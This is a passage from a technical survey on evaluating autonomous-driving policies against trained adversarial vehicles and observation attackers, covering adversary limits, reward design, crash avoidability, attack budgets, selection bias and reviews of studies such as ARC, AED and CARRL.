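If the limits on the adversary are too loose, every driver crashes more often, including the best possible one. In *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024), an adversary with wider ranges of acceleration and steering challenged the tested car more often, but some of its crashes were unnatural, such as T-shaped collisions. Overly tight limits hide real faults. In the worked example, an adversary that couldn't change lanes would never expose the long-gap driver.

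Some researchers check after a crash whether it was avoidable. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) places objects in the path of a car and calculates whether braking at up to 8 m/s² would have prevented the collision. When the object was half a second ahead, braking could not have prevented the collision in 22% of cases in one dataset and 28% in another. At longer look-ahead times, it always could have. The check considers only braking along the car's recorded path, so it may count a crash as unavoidable when the car could have swerved. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) counts a crash as avoidable if the camera and the laser scanner both detected the other vehicle in at least 90% of the last 60 frames. This rule does not check whether the car had room to stop.

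Retraining the driver can give more direct evidence of whether it could have avoided the crashes. Doreste and colleagues resumed their driver's training against the strongest adversary, which had caused a crash in every test episode. The retrained drivers had a 0% crash rate against it, which they achieved by slowing to the minimum speed, so the crashes were avoidable. This result doesn't show how the retrained drivers would do against a fresh adversary, because they had trained against this one.

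It is also possible to build avoidability into the attack. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, define a value for each state s:

$$V_h^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t}h(s_t)$$

Here h is −1 while the tested car keeps a small safety distance from every other vehicle, and a large positive number when it doesn't. If the value is zero or less, at least one driver could stay safe from that state on. Chen and colleagues call the set of such states the largest feasible region. Their adversary gets its usual reward for attacking while the tested car stays inside the region. Once the car leaves the region, or is about to, the adversary is rewarded for making the situation survivable again.

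*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea one move at a time. The attacking vehicle can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s² and turn at up to 1.5 radians per second. Of the 3,969 possible combinations, the program considers only the 20 most likely under a model of human driving. It heavily penalises any that would make a crash unavoidable, then picks the one that brings the two cars closest. SaFeR doesn't train an adversary against a particular policy, but a fresh adversary could work under the same restrictions.

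Both methods estimate the feasible region with a neural network that learns from recorded simulations. If the network wrongly classifies a state as infeasible, the adversary will avoid what may be a real weakness. The value differs from the worst-case safety value in the previous section because it doesn't assume that the adversary will make the most harmful move at every later step. A state can therefore count as feasible even though a worst-case adversary could force a crash from it.

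Fault is a separate question from avoidability, because a driver can sometimes avoid a crash that is legally someone else's fault. In *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a driver at a junction without traffic lights. Their strongest attacker caused crashes in 96% of episodes, but the driver broke the researchers' right-of-way rule in only 70%. In at least 26% of episodes, the driver crashed without making what the researchers counted as a driving error.

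### Choosing the adversary's reward

The adversary's reward determines which failures it looks for. Three rewards are common, and each tends to miss something.

| Reward | Advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A collision | Corresponds directly to the crash rate | Stalling, leaving the road, and crashes that the adversary never happens to cause early in training |
| A small gap | Gives the adversary feedback even without a crash | Failures at a distance, such as swerving off the road |
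| The negative of the driver's own reward | Includes everything the driver's reward penalises | Crashes, if delaying the driver is easier and costs it nearly as much |

*Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025) uses a pure collision reward. The attacker slightly falsifies the tested car's observations, rather than controlling another vehicle, so that the car accelerates or brakes at the wrong moment. It earns a reward only if this leads to a crash, so an attacker that hasn't yet caused one gets no information about whether it came close.

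The adversary can be rewarded for small gaps between vehicles. *Realistic Extreme Behavior Generation for Improved AV Testing* (2024) searches realistic behaviours for the one that brings two vehicles closest together at any moment. But distance is an imperfect measure of danger, because driving alongside a car at the same speed can produce the same minimum gap as narrowly missing it head-on.

Pinto and colleagues rewarded the adversary with the negative of the driver's reward, which matches the zero-sum game. Depending on how the driver's reward is defined, this can teach the adversary to block the car rather than crash into it. In the experiments of Fan and colleagues, the driver earns up to 1 point per step for speed and loses 1 point for a collision, in episodes of at most 30 steps. Suppose the adversary could either block the car for the last 20 steps or crash into it at the start of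 them. Blocking would deprive the driver of 20 points. A crash would deprive it of 21, because the episode would end and the collision penalty would apply. But if the crash worked only 90% of the time and otherwise left the driver unaffected, the average loss would be 18.9 points. The adversary would then learn to block, and the test would show few crashes.

Doreste and colleagues reward their adversary for driving well, for closing in on the tested car and for causing a crash. They argue that rewarding good driving discourages reckless attacks that no driver could avoid. This mixed reward is a compromise, because an adversary trained this way may pass up a more damaging attack to keep driving well.

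Guo and colleagues make the balance adjustable. At low intensity their attacker mostly earns reward for its own progress, and at high intensity for obstructing the tested car. A collision costs it a point at the two lowest of five settings and earns it a point at the three highest. They tested three drivers:

| Driver | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 2% crashes | 28% | 98% |
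| Learned, without memory | 0% | 44% | 96% |
| Learned, with memory | 30% | 32% | 98% |

Ranking the three drivers at only one intensity could be misleading. The driver with memory looks by far the worst at the lowest intensity, the one without memory crashes most at the middle intensity, and all three are almost indistinguishable at the highest. The training procedure also picks the driving policy at random for each episode, so the attacker doesn't specialise against one driver as a true fresh adversary would.

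### Finding different kinds of failure

An adversary usually settles on one attack that works, even if the policy has several weaknesses. To find more of them, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AED*, used a language model to write a separate reward for training adversaries to cause each of three kinds of crash: during a left lane change, during a right lane change, and from behind. The comparison method, VDARS, used a single handwritten reward. Both methods controlled two or three vehicles around a frozen driver, and only crashes that were the driver's fault counted. Each adversary trained for 10 million steps, with three random seeds.

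Against a driver that had learned by reinforcement learning, two adversarial vehicles on a highway produced these results:

| Type of crash | One handwritten reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Left lane change | 25.8% | 90.0% |
| Right lane change | 0% | 100% |
| Rear-end | 1.9% | 31.1% |

A researcher using only the handwritten reward would have concluded that the driver changed lanes to the right safely. Qiu and colleagues also tested two conventional planners and repeated the experiment at a roundabout. In every setting, three rounds of training with the separate rewards uncovered all or nearly all of the three crash types, while training with the handwritten reward typically uncovered one or two.

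The separate rewards weren't always better. At the roundabout, the adversary trained with the handwritten reward caused rear-end crashes in 13.9% of runs against one planner, compared with 3.3% for the one trained with the separate reward. It makes sense to try both and keep the stronger attack for each type of crash.

AED also needs more training than the 10 million steps alone. In the example they describe in detail, Qiu and colleagues had the language model write six candidate rewards for one crash type. They trained adversaries with each reward, and a person watched videos of the results and chose the best one. They then trained another model to tell the intended crashes from other kinds, and used it to train the final adversary. With three adversarial vehicles, this last step raised the rate of left-lane-change crashes from 32% to 89%. That one adversary therefore took at least seven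 training runs, and the attack budget should include them all.

### Choosing the starting weights

An adversary that starts from random weights has no built-in preference for a particular attack. But it first has to learn to control a vehicle and get near the tested car, which can use up much of the training budget. If the budget is small, a low crash rate may only mean that the adversary has not yet learned to drive well.

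Starting from the training adversary avoids this because that adversary can already drive and attack. If the researcher also keeps the original version as a candidate, the final result can't be lower than the training loss, apart from sampling error. The drawback is that the policy has learned to handle this adversary throughout training, and training the adversary further may only refine the attacks it already uses.

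Doreste and colleagues start their adversary from the frozen driver's weights. The adversary can then drive well from the beginning, as long as both cars have the same kinds of observations and actions. In one of the two crash patterns they illustrate, the cars change lanes at the same moment and collide. The shared weights may explain this, but the researchers didn't try other starting points, so their experiment can't show whether the choice helped or hurt.

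An adversary can also learn from earlier attacks. Fan and colleagues collected 250,000 examples from successful attacks and trained an "expert" to imitate them. Their guided attacker is penalised for departing from the expert's behaviour, and the penalty shrinks as the attacker improves. They compared it with an attacker that learned without an expert. Both could distort the car's observations at most four times per episode and trained for 512,000 steps with five seeds. Without an attack, the tested drivers, which were trained with three standard algorithms, crashed in at most 2% of episodes.

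| Driver's training algorithm and task | Plain attacker | Guided attacker |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, left turn | 54.7% | 63.7% |
| PPO, merging | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| SAC, left turn | 72.3% | 81.2% |
| SAC, merging | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| TD3, left turn | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| TD3, merging | 65.5% | 56.0% |

The guided attacker gained 8.4 percentage points on average, but nearly all of this came from one case, where the crash rate doubled. Without that case, the average gain is 1.8 points. In the last case, guidance made the attacker weaker. Guidance can therefore help a search succeed when it would otherwise fail, but it isn't reliable enough to replace a plain attacker. The comparison also leaves out the computation used to train the earlier attackers that supplied the examples.

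### Trying many settings

Reinforcement learning results depend on the design of the network and on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each update. Guo and colleagues attacked the same driver at the same intensity with three learned attackers. One adapted from earlier work caused crashes in 6% of episodes, a version of their own method in 42%, and their full method in 96%. The full method differs from the 42% version only by an attention mechanism, which helps a network focus on the most relevant parts of its input. A researcher who had tried only the first attacker would have reported that the driver was fairly safe.

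In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested whether attack settings that work well against one policy also work well against another. Their attackers falsify the observations of simulated robots rather than acting as other vehicles, so the results may not carry over to traffic. They tested six defences, which are training methods intended to make the robot's controller robust. They attacked each defence with the same 432 combinations of settings and listed the strongest 5%, about 22 per defence.

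Settings that produced a very damaging attacker against one defence often produced a weak one against another. If a researcher tunes an attacker against one policy and reuses the settings on a second, the second may look robust only because the settings don't suit attacks on it. A fair comparison requires tuning the attacker separately against each policy, with the same budget for each.

Two of the six defences co-train the policy with an adversary that falsifies its observations. Results for one of them, PA-ATLA, show why new attackers should include kinds that the policy hasn't met. On a simulated two-legged walker, the PA-ATLA controller averaged about 5,780 points without an attack and about 3,740 against the strongest new attacker of the kind it had trained with. It averaged only about 1,620 against a different kind, which learns to estimate how good the controller's actions are and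 uses those estimates to choose its distortions. Scores varied widely, but testing only with the familiar kind would have missed much of the damage.

Testing this thoroughly takes a lot of computation. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each controller, and testing the six methods took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot. The controllers were tiny networks with two layers of 64 units. The same search could take far more processor time for a driving policy in detailed traffic.

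Trying randomly chosen settings takes less computation than searching them systematically. Andam and colleagues tried 7, 14, 28 and 56 random combinations. None of these searches beat their systematic search, although the larger ones came closer to its strongest attacks. A small random search may therefore find obvious weaknesses, but finding none is weak evidence that a policy is safe.

### Selecting and re-testing the strongest attacker

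An average over all attackers can be misleading because the worst case depends on the strongest attacker. Andam and colleagues found that the controller with the best average score failed badly against some attackers, while another controller had no such failures. They recommend reporting the worst result or the average over the worst few percent of results.

Averages over random seeds have the same problem. Fan and colleagues' plain attacker caused crashes in 39.2% of episodes on average in the worst-performing case, with a spread of 22.9 points. If that spread is the standard deviation across the five seeds, at least one seed must have had a crash rate of at least 49%. The average helps in judging how reliably the training method works, but the strongest of the five attackers gives a tighter bound on the driver's worst case.

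Picking the maximum creates a different problem, selection bias. If 30 attackers each truly cause crashes in 10% of episodes, and each is tested on 100 episodes, the highest measured crash rate will typically be about 16% by chance, even though no attacker is better than any other. This 16% isn't a valid lower bound on the driver's worst-case crash rate, because the true rate against the selected attacker is only 10%.

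Running more episodes per attacker reduces the bias, while comparing more attackers increases it. With 1,000 episodes each, the best of 30 such attackers would appear to cause crashes about 12% of the time, and the best of 2,328 about 13%.

To remove the selection bias, the researcher tests the selected attacker again on episodes that weren't used to train or select it. In the example, a new test of 1,000 episodes would give a result between about 8% and 12% in 95% of cases. The new episodes should have new starting positions and speeds, in case the attacker has learned to exploit only the old ones. Re-testing all 30 attackers and again reporting the highest score would bring back the bias.

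Doreste and colleagues trained ten adversaries and tested each one ten times, with 2,000 newly generated episodes per test. The adversaries' average crash rates ranged from 90% to 100%, with an overall average of 95%, so the result didn't depend on one lucky training run. A lead car that chose its actions at random caused crashes in 39% of episodes, so the starting situations were evidently difficult even without a deliberate attack. Training the adversaries raised the crash rate by the other 56 percentage points.

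### Plotting loss against attack budget

A curve of the driver's loss against the attack budget is more informative than a single crash rate, because it can show whether the search was still finding stronger attackers when it stopped. To plot the curve, the researcher selects the strongest attacker so far at several points during the search and re-tests it on new episodes. The horizontal axis should count every simulation step up to that point, including those used in failed runs, tuning and any earlier attacks that supplied examples.

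Suppose two policies give the following results in an invented test:

| Total attack budget | Policy A crashes | Policy B crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million steps | 6% | 3% |
| 10 million steps | 9% | 4% |
| 100 million steps | 10% | 25% |

A test that stopped at 10 million steps would favour policy B, but the longer search finds an attack that makes B perform much worse than A. A test that ends while the curve is still rising has stopped too early, though an attack like this can also turn up after the curve has flattened.

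The experiments in this section used very different budgets:

| Study | What the attacker controls | Training per attacker | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doreste and colleagues | The lead car | 2,000 episodes of at most 30 decisions | 10 training runs |
| Guo and colleagues | One nearby vehicle | 200,000 steps per scenario | 3 seeds in testing |
| Fan and colleagues | The tested car's observations | 512,000 steps | 5 seeds |
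| Qiu and colleagues | Two or three nearby vehicles | 10 million steps | 3 seeds |
| Andam and colleagues | A simulated robot's observations | Up to 2 million steps | 2,328 attackers per controller |

Step counts aren't directly comparable across simulators, because a step may last a second in one and a fraction of a second in another. Within one simulator, researchers can give every policy the same step budget and compare the curves.

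### What a report needs to state

Two policies are comparable only if the tests used the same adversary class, measured the same loss and had similar attack budgets. A report should therefore give:

- the version of the frozen policy, what it trained against, and whether it chooses actions at random
- what the adversary can control and observe, with its limits on speed, acceleration, position and number of vehicles
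- how the researchers decided whether a crash was avoidable, and how many crashes they excluded
- the adversary's reward, and the loss in the final results if it is different
- the adversary's starting weights and any examples from earlier attacks
- all the settings and seeds tried, including failed runs, and the total number of simulation steps
- how the researchers selected the strongest attacker, and its result on new episodes with a margin of error
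- the curve of loss against attack budget, along with the policy's loss against its training adversary and against a vehicle that acts at random

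## Driving experiments that train new adversaries

Few driving studies have trained new adversaries against a policy that had already trained with others. Earlier work used trained adversaries to compare drivers that had not trained with any. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) used TORCS, a car-racing simulator, to compare a driver trained by reinforcement learning with Olethros, a program that planned its moves with a model of the car's motion. They trained an adversary to ram each driver, rewarding it with 200 points for a collision and penalizing it more the farther it was from the target.

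The adversaries took about 470 training episodes to converge against Olethros and 890 against the learned driver. Once trained, they hit Olethros after 22.4 seconds on average and the learned driver after 51.3 seconds. Behzadan and Munir concluded that the learned driver was more resilient to direct collisions. But neither measure is a crash rate, and an adversary would also take longer to catch a faster car.

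The adversary also had no limits on its driving. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020), Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden objected that it approached from behind at high speed, so a crash was very hard to avoid and would have been the adversary's fault. Their own adversary drives the lead car on a straight highway and controls only its acceleration. The car under test tries to keep a headway of two seconds, where headway is the distance to the lead car divided by the follower's speed.

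The researchers tested two neural-network followers, one trained by imitating a demonstration driver and the other by reinforcement learning. Neither crashed in ten hours of simulated driving behind a lead car with hand-designed manoeuvres, some of them emergencies. The imitation follower looked safer because it never came closer than 24 metres to the lead car, while the other came within 8 metres. The researchers then trained five adversaries against each follower in each of four speed ranges. Each adversary trained for 2,500 episodes, which lasted five minutes unless the cars collided.

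| Lead car's speed range | Imitation follower, average collisions | Reinforcement-learning follower, average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 17 to 30 m/s | 486.6 | 0 |
| 17 to 35 m/s | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 to 30 m/s | 799.6 | 0 |
| 12 to 35 m/s | 644.0 | 2.0 |

Testing against the adversaries reversed the ranking from the ten-hour test. The adversaries learned two tactics against the imitation follower. One adversary kept speeding up and slowing down until the follower was close and accelerating hard, then braked as hard as it could. Another slowed right down, sped up to its maximum and braked while the follower was rushing to catch up. Both tactics exploit a flaw in the follower, which accelerates whenever it is more than two seconds behind, even if the lead car is already braking.

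Raising the lead car's top speed from 30 to 35 m/s reduced the imitation follower's collisions, even though the adversary didn't have to use the extra speed. This is probably because the wider range was harder to search, as with the poker attacker that did worse with more actions. The reinforcement-learning follower crashed only when the top speed was 35 m/s, so it never crashed in the range that produced the most crashes for the imitation follower.

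### ARC

In 2021 Kuutti and the same two colleagues published ARC, which is still the clearest driving example of testing co-trained policies with fresh adversaries. They started from the imitation follower and trained it with adversaries to try to remove its weaknesses. The follower is a small network even for its time, with three hidden layers of 50 units. It observes its own speed, its speed relative to the lead car and the headway, and controls the accelerator and brake.

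The lead car stays between 12 and 30 m/s, the range that had produced the most collisions for this follower. It can brake at up to 6 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The road's friction coefficient varies between 0.4 and 1.0, and neither car can observe it. At each step the adversary's reward is one divided by the headway in seconds, capped at 100, so it earns 0.5 when the follower is two seconds behind and 10 when the follower is a tenth of a second behind.

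The follower has no reward of its own. Instead, both networks train on the adversary's loss, which has the form

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\alpha(b\mid s)\,\mathrm{Adv}(s,b)-\beta H$$

Here α(b | s) is the probability that the adversary chooses acceleration b in situation s. The advantage Adv(s, b) is how much better that choice turned out than the adversary's usual result in s. H measures how random the adversary's choices are, and the small constant β encourages it to keep trying new ones. The adversary adjusts its parameters to lower this loss, which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, while the follower adjusts its parameters to raise the loss.

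To let the follower learn in this way, Kuutti and colleagues gave the training adversary one extra observation, the follower's current pedal command. The loss then depends on the follower's network, so the program can calculate how each of the follower's parameters affects it. The researchers therefore don't need to design a reward for the follower, but this is an indirect way to prevent crashes, because the loss is meant to improve the adversary's choices and a higher value doesn't always mean fewer collisions.

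A second term, the distillation loss, penalises the follower for departing from the original imitation policy. If a is the follower's pedal command and a_IL is the command the original would have given in the same situation, the follower minimises

$$-\mathcal{L}+\lambda\,|a-a_{IL}|$$

with λ set to 50,000. This should keep the follower's ordinary driving intact while it learns to handle attacks.

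Kuutti and colleagues first trained adversaries against the unmodified follower for 2,500 episodes. They then trained the follower and adversaries together for another 2,500 episodes, split across 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 parallel simulations, each with its own adversary. For comparison, they trained two followers, one with the distillation loss and one without, against a single fixed adversary.

To test each result, they froze the follower and trained five new adversaries against it for 2,500 episodes each. They also ran every follower in ordinary highway traffic. The collision counts with new adversaries are averages per training run.

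| How the follower was trained | Mean headway in ordinary traffic | Collisions in ordinary traffic | Collisions with new adversaries | First collision with a new adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1.99 s | 0 | 800 | Episode 245 |
| One fixed adversary, no distillation | 21.08 s | 0 | 0 | None |
| One fixed adversary | 3.30 s | 55 | 2,490 | Episode 3 |
| 1 co-trained adversary | 2.02 s | 0 | 1,150 | Episode 16 |
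| 5 co-trained adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 456 | Episode 538 |
| 10 co-trained adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 224 | Episode 532 |
| 25 co-trained adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 78 | Episode 1,146 |
| 50 co-trained adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 320 | Episode 775 |

Co-training with one adversary left the follower more vulnerable to new adversaries than no adversarial training did. New adversaries made it crash in 46% of episodes, compared with 32% for the original follower, and found a weakness after 16 episodes on average instead of 245. The problem did not show up in ordinary traffic, where the follower kept a normal headway and never crashed. A developer who had not tested it against new adversaries could easily have mistaken it for an improvement.

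Training against a fixed adversary with the distillation loss went much worse. The follower crashed in 99.6% of episodes with new adversaries and had 55 collisions in ordinary traffic, where the original had none. The follower had overfitted to the one adversary it trained against and become worse at following normal cars.

Kuutti and colleagues report that co-training with 25 adversaries reduced collisions by 90.25%, from 800 to 78. With 50 adversaries, the count rose to 320. They suggest that each adversary got too little training, since 2,500 episodes shared among 50 simulations leaves only 50 each. Luck in training the follower could also explain some of the difference. More adversaries might still help if total training grew with their number.

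### Zero collisions at 585 metres

The only follower without a collision had trained against a fixed adversary without the distillation loss. On average, it stayed 21 seconds, or about 585 metres, behind the lead car, which is too far for the lead car to affect it much. The original stayed 57 metres behind.

A follower that never exceeds 12 m/s would be useless in traffic, but it can't run into a lead car that never goes below 12 m/s, however the lead car drives. If the loss counts only crashes and the follower starts with enough room to slow down, the game value is therefore zero, and any follower's exploitability equals its worst-case crash rate.

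A fairer benchmark is a driver that keeps a normal headway, and such a driver should be able to avoid these crashes too. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, two seconds or 60 metres apart, when the lead car brakes at 6 m/s² until it reaches 12 m/s. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, the follower can brake at only about 3.9 m/s². If it reacts after half a second, the gap shrinks by

$$18\times 0.5+\frac{18^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{3.9}-\frac{1}{6}\right)\approx 23.5\text{ metres}$$

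which leaves more than 36 metres. The lead car can cause a crash only if the follower has already made a mistake, such as racing to close the gap. The limits in ARC therefore do their job, and the crashes with new adversaries are good evidence of faults in the follower.

The comparison also shows why crash counts should be paired with a measure of progress. The follower at 585 metres is perfect if only crashes are counted. It would have scored badly, even without an adversary, if the loss had included a penalty for falling behind.

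### Weighing the collision counts

The 78 collisions come from the adversaries' whole training, including early episodes in which they had learned little. If the collisions were spread evenly over the episodes after the average first collision, at episode 1,146, the crash rate in those episodes was about 6%, compared with 3% over the whole of training. But the total could also be 78 if the adversaries caused almost no collisions until the last 150 episodes and then caused one in half of those.

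Apart from sampling error, an average over training is still a valid lower bound on the worst-case crash rate, but it is loose. Re-testing the strongest of the five finished adversaries on new episodes would have given a tighter bound.

The late first collision also suggests that a test with a small attack budget can miss failures. A test that stopped after 1,000 episodes might well have found no crashes for the follower trained with 25 adversaries, and nobody knows what 25,000 episodes would have found.

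There is some evidence of an overfitting gap. By the end of co-training, the 25 training adversaries' average reward had settled at about 0.5 per step, which is what they would earn from a follower at its normal two-second headway, so they had mostly stopped disrupting the follower. New adversaries still caused crashes in 3% of episodes. The gap is therefore probably a few percentage points, but Kuutti and colleagues don't give the training adversaries' collision count, which is needed for an exact figure.

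The new adversaries have the same limits, reward and learning algorithm as the old ones, and much the same network, so they may tend to find the kinds of attack that the follower has already learned to handle. In tests on simulated robots by Andam and colleagues, an unfamiliar kind of attacker did much more damage than a familiar one, which suggests that this similarity matters.

Unlike the old adversaries, the new ones can't see the follower's pedal command. This may slow their learning but doesn't limit the attacks available to them, because the follower computes the command from its speed, the relative speed and the headway. The new adversaries observe all three, so they could in principle learn to predict the command.

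In 2020, Kuutti and colleagues tested an ordinary reinforcement-learning follower, trained by a different method from ARC's. It had no collisions, while the best ARC follower had 78 in the same speed range with the same number of adversaries and episodes. ARC greatly improved a weak policy, but the result doesn't show that co-training is the best way to get a robust one. The 2020 follower did crash occasionally once the lead car could reach 35 m/s, and the published ARC tests don't include new adversaries with that higher top speed.

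The cars in this task stay in one lane, so the adversary and the follower can only speed up and slow down. The results don't cover cut-ins, crossing traffic or several vehicles acting together. The number of attackers can matter a great deal. *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* (2021) trained attackers against four driving policies and counted only crashes for which the tested car was responsible. A single attacker found no weakness in a policy trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Across the experiments, two or three attackers succeeded significantly more often than one. A follower that can handle any single lead car may still be unable to avoid a crash when a second car blocks its way out.

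### Re-testing without a new adversary

Many studies train a driver against an adversary and then report that the driver has become more robust. The meaning of that improvement depends on which adversary the researchers used in the final test.

In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) used two cars that had learned to cross a T-junction from camera images in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. They froze both cars' policies, trained an adversarial car against one of the two for 101 episodes, and tested it against both. They then froze the adversary's policy, retrained the original two cars in its presence, and tested them with it again.

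They did this with two adversaries, one rewarded for collisions and for leaving the road, and the other only for leaving the road. The table gives the two drivers' average rates of collision with other cars, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both rates were 0 before the researchers added an adversary.

| Adversary's reward | Driver | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions and leaving the road | 1 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
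| Collisions and leaving the road | 2 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Leaving the road | 1 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Leaving the road | 2 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

Retraining helped a lot with the adversary that left the road. With the one that sought collisions, both drivers left the road less often after retraining but hit other cars more often, even though they had practised against that exact opponent. Sharif and Marijan explain that the drivers could rarely recover from deliberate collisions and so didn't learn to avoid them, a problem that avoidability limits are meant to solve.

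The collision-seeking adversary was also the weaker attacker at first. The other adversary caused a collision rate of 0.55 for the first driver by swerving off the road, so the collision-seeking adversary fell at least 0.35 short of the worst case. Its reward was still fluctuating when training stopped after 101 episodes.

Even the good results, 0.08 and 0.07, are losses against an adversary used in training. They don't estimate residual exploitability, because the adversary had no chance to adapt to the retrained drivers. Sharif and Marijan list retraining the adversary as future work.

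*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* has the same limitation. Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) trained a highway driver among rule-based cars, trained adversaries against it, and then trained a new driver among those adversaries. Over 100 test runs with the same adversaries, the new driver earned more reward and lasted longer than the old one. They give no collision counts. The experiment shows that a driver can learn to cope with particular opponents, but not whether new opponents would defeat it.

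In *VCAT*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained a driver against an attacker that gets extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, so that it doesn't settle on one kind of crash. They then tested this hardened driver against other kinds of attacker. Against one trained with TD3, another standard algorithm, the driver avoided a crash in 97%, 89% and 94% of runs at three junctions. Cai and colleagues don't specify whether they trained the TD3 attacker against the hardened driver, which would make this a fresh-adversary test, or against the original driver, which would make it a swap test.

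Either way, the experiments lack the most demanding combination, a new VCAT attacker trained against the hardened driver. In the attack experiments, the VCAT attacker was more effective than the TD3 attacker at two of the three junctions. The TD3 attacker was slightly stronger at the third, where the hardened driver did worst, at 89%. A new VCAT attacker might therefore have caused more crashes at the other two.

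Cai and colleagues tested their attacker on drivers that had trained with something else. A driver hardened with DDPG, a predecessor of TD3, crashed in about 92% of runs at the junction without traffic lights. In a separate experiment, the same kind of attacker made an unhardened driver crash there in 83% of runs. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but like ARC's result with one co-trained adversary, they suggest that some adversarial training doesn't help against a different attacker and may hurt.

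### Adversaries that falsify observations

Two recent studies co-train driving policies with an adversary that alters what the car observes and leaves the other vehicles unchanged. ARC uses a different class of adversary. Both studies use an unprotected left turn across oncoming traffic in the SUMO traffic simulator.

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) trains a driver called IGCARL, and Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, train one called CARRL. CARRL's adversary can act on at most 5 of an episode's 30 steps. The two drivers had these collision rates under attack:

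| Largest change to an observation | IGCARL | CARRL |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 4.0% | Not tested |
| 0.03 | 25.5% | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | 12.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.07 | Not tested | 38.7% |

IGCARL crashed half as often under the larger attack as under the medium one. For a single frozen policy, the lower rate can't be the worst case, because an adversary that may change an observation by 0.05 may also change it by 0.03. If both tests used the same policy, the attacker with the looser limit produced a collision rate at least 12.7 percentage points below the worst case. The headline comparison, 12.8% for IGCARL against 31.8% for DARRL, the strongest earlier method, uses this looser limit. DARRL's collision rate also fell, from 42.8% to 31.8%, when the attack became larger, so the problem is probably in the adversary's search rather than in one driving policy.

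CARRL's collision rate barely changed between limits of 0.03 and 0.05, then increased almost ninefold at 0.07. Testing only the two smaller limits would have given little reason to expect this. Even at 0.07, CARRL crashed less often than the other methods, the best of which crashed in 61.3% of episodes. But it drove more slowly, averaging 11.0 m/s without attacks, compared with 13.0 m/s for an ordinary PPO driver.

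Wei and colleagues alternate between training the driver and training the adversary. They don't say whether they trained a new adversary against each finished driver for the test. If they reused the adversary from CARRL's training, the comparison favours CARRL, because only CARRL had already trained against that adversary.

Part of the attack adapts to the tested driver even when the adversary is old. The adversary's network selects when to attack and which acceleration to induce. For each attack, a separate program then takes up to 50 small steps, guided by the tested driver's own network, to find a false observation that produces this acceleration. But an old adversary has had no chance to learn when this particular driver is most vulnerable.

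Collision rates under attack can vary widely between studies. With the same limit of 0.05, DARRL crashed in 31.8% of episodes in the IGCARL tests and 57.8% in the CARRL tests. Without any attack, its collision rates were 1.5% and 18.3% respectively, so part of the difference comes from retraining DARRL, not from the attackers.

### Recent traffic experiments

Newer studies with adversarial traffic have come close to testing a driving policy against a freshly trained adversary, but have not clearly done so. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports two relevant comparisons for ADV-0, which alternates between training a driver and training a traffic model.

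One comparison measures how much an attacker gains from learning. Drivers that had trained with the full method averaged a return of 44.6 against an attacker that only selected harmful paths from a fixed model, and 43.5 against an attacker whose model had also learned from the driver's failures, a drop of 2.5%. Drivers that had trained with the simpler attacker dropped 4.9%, from 41.0 to 39.0. The full method therefore seems to make drivers less sensitive to a learning attacker. But the comparison covers only return, not crashes, and it is between two versions of one attack method. It does not isolate what a new attacker would gain from training against a finished driver.

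The other comparison uses attackers fine-tuned against particular drivers. They made a driver trained with PPO crash in 40.7% of runs, up from 16.8% in replayed traffic. These attackers are much closer to a best response, but the driver is listed only as trained with PPO, so the figure isn't evidence about how exploitable a driver remains after co-training. The simpler "Heuristic" attacker made the same driver crash in 69.6% of runs. If its paths are within the limits that ADV-0 allows, the fine-tuned attackers fell at least 28.9 percentage points short of the highest possible crash rate.

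*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) fine-tunes a driver on traffic from a diffusion model, which refines random noise into vehicle paths. The generator adapts its attacks to the driver in the simulation. The paper then tests the driver on traffic scenes that the fine-tuning didn't include, at both the original attack strength and twice that strength. Using new scenes guards against memorisation of the training scenes, but a different attack method, or the same one after further training, might still find weaknesses that this generator misses.

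Outside driving, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a defence called PATROL in the strategy game StarCraft II, then retrained the adversaries and attacked again. The defended players' robustness collapsed under the second attack, but that attack also changed the density of adversaries on the map, so retraining may not fully explain the collapse.

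## Tests with adversaries borrowed from other training runs

Most driving studies that test a policy against unfamiliar attackers use attackers that already exist. In a swap test, researchers repeat the same co-training with several random seeds, freeze the resulting policies and test each one against the adversaries from the other runs. Driving studies more often use a wider form, in which researchers train policies with several attack methods and then test every policy in the traffic that each method generates. None of these attackers has trained against the policy under test, so they find its particular faults only by chance.

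### Reading a table of swaps

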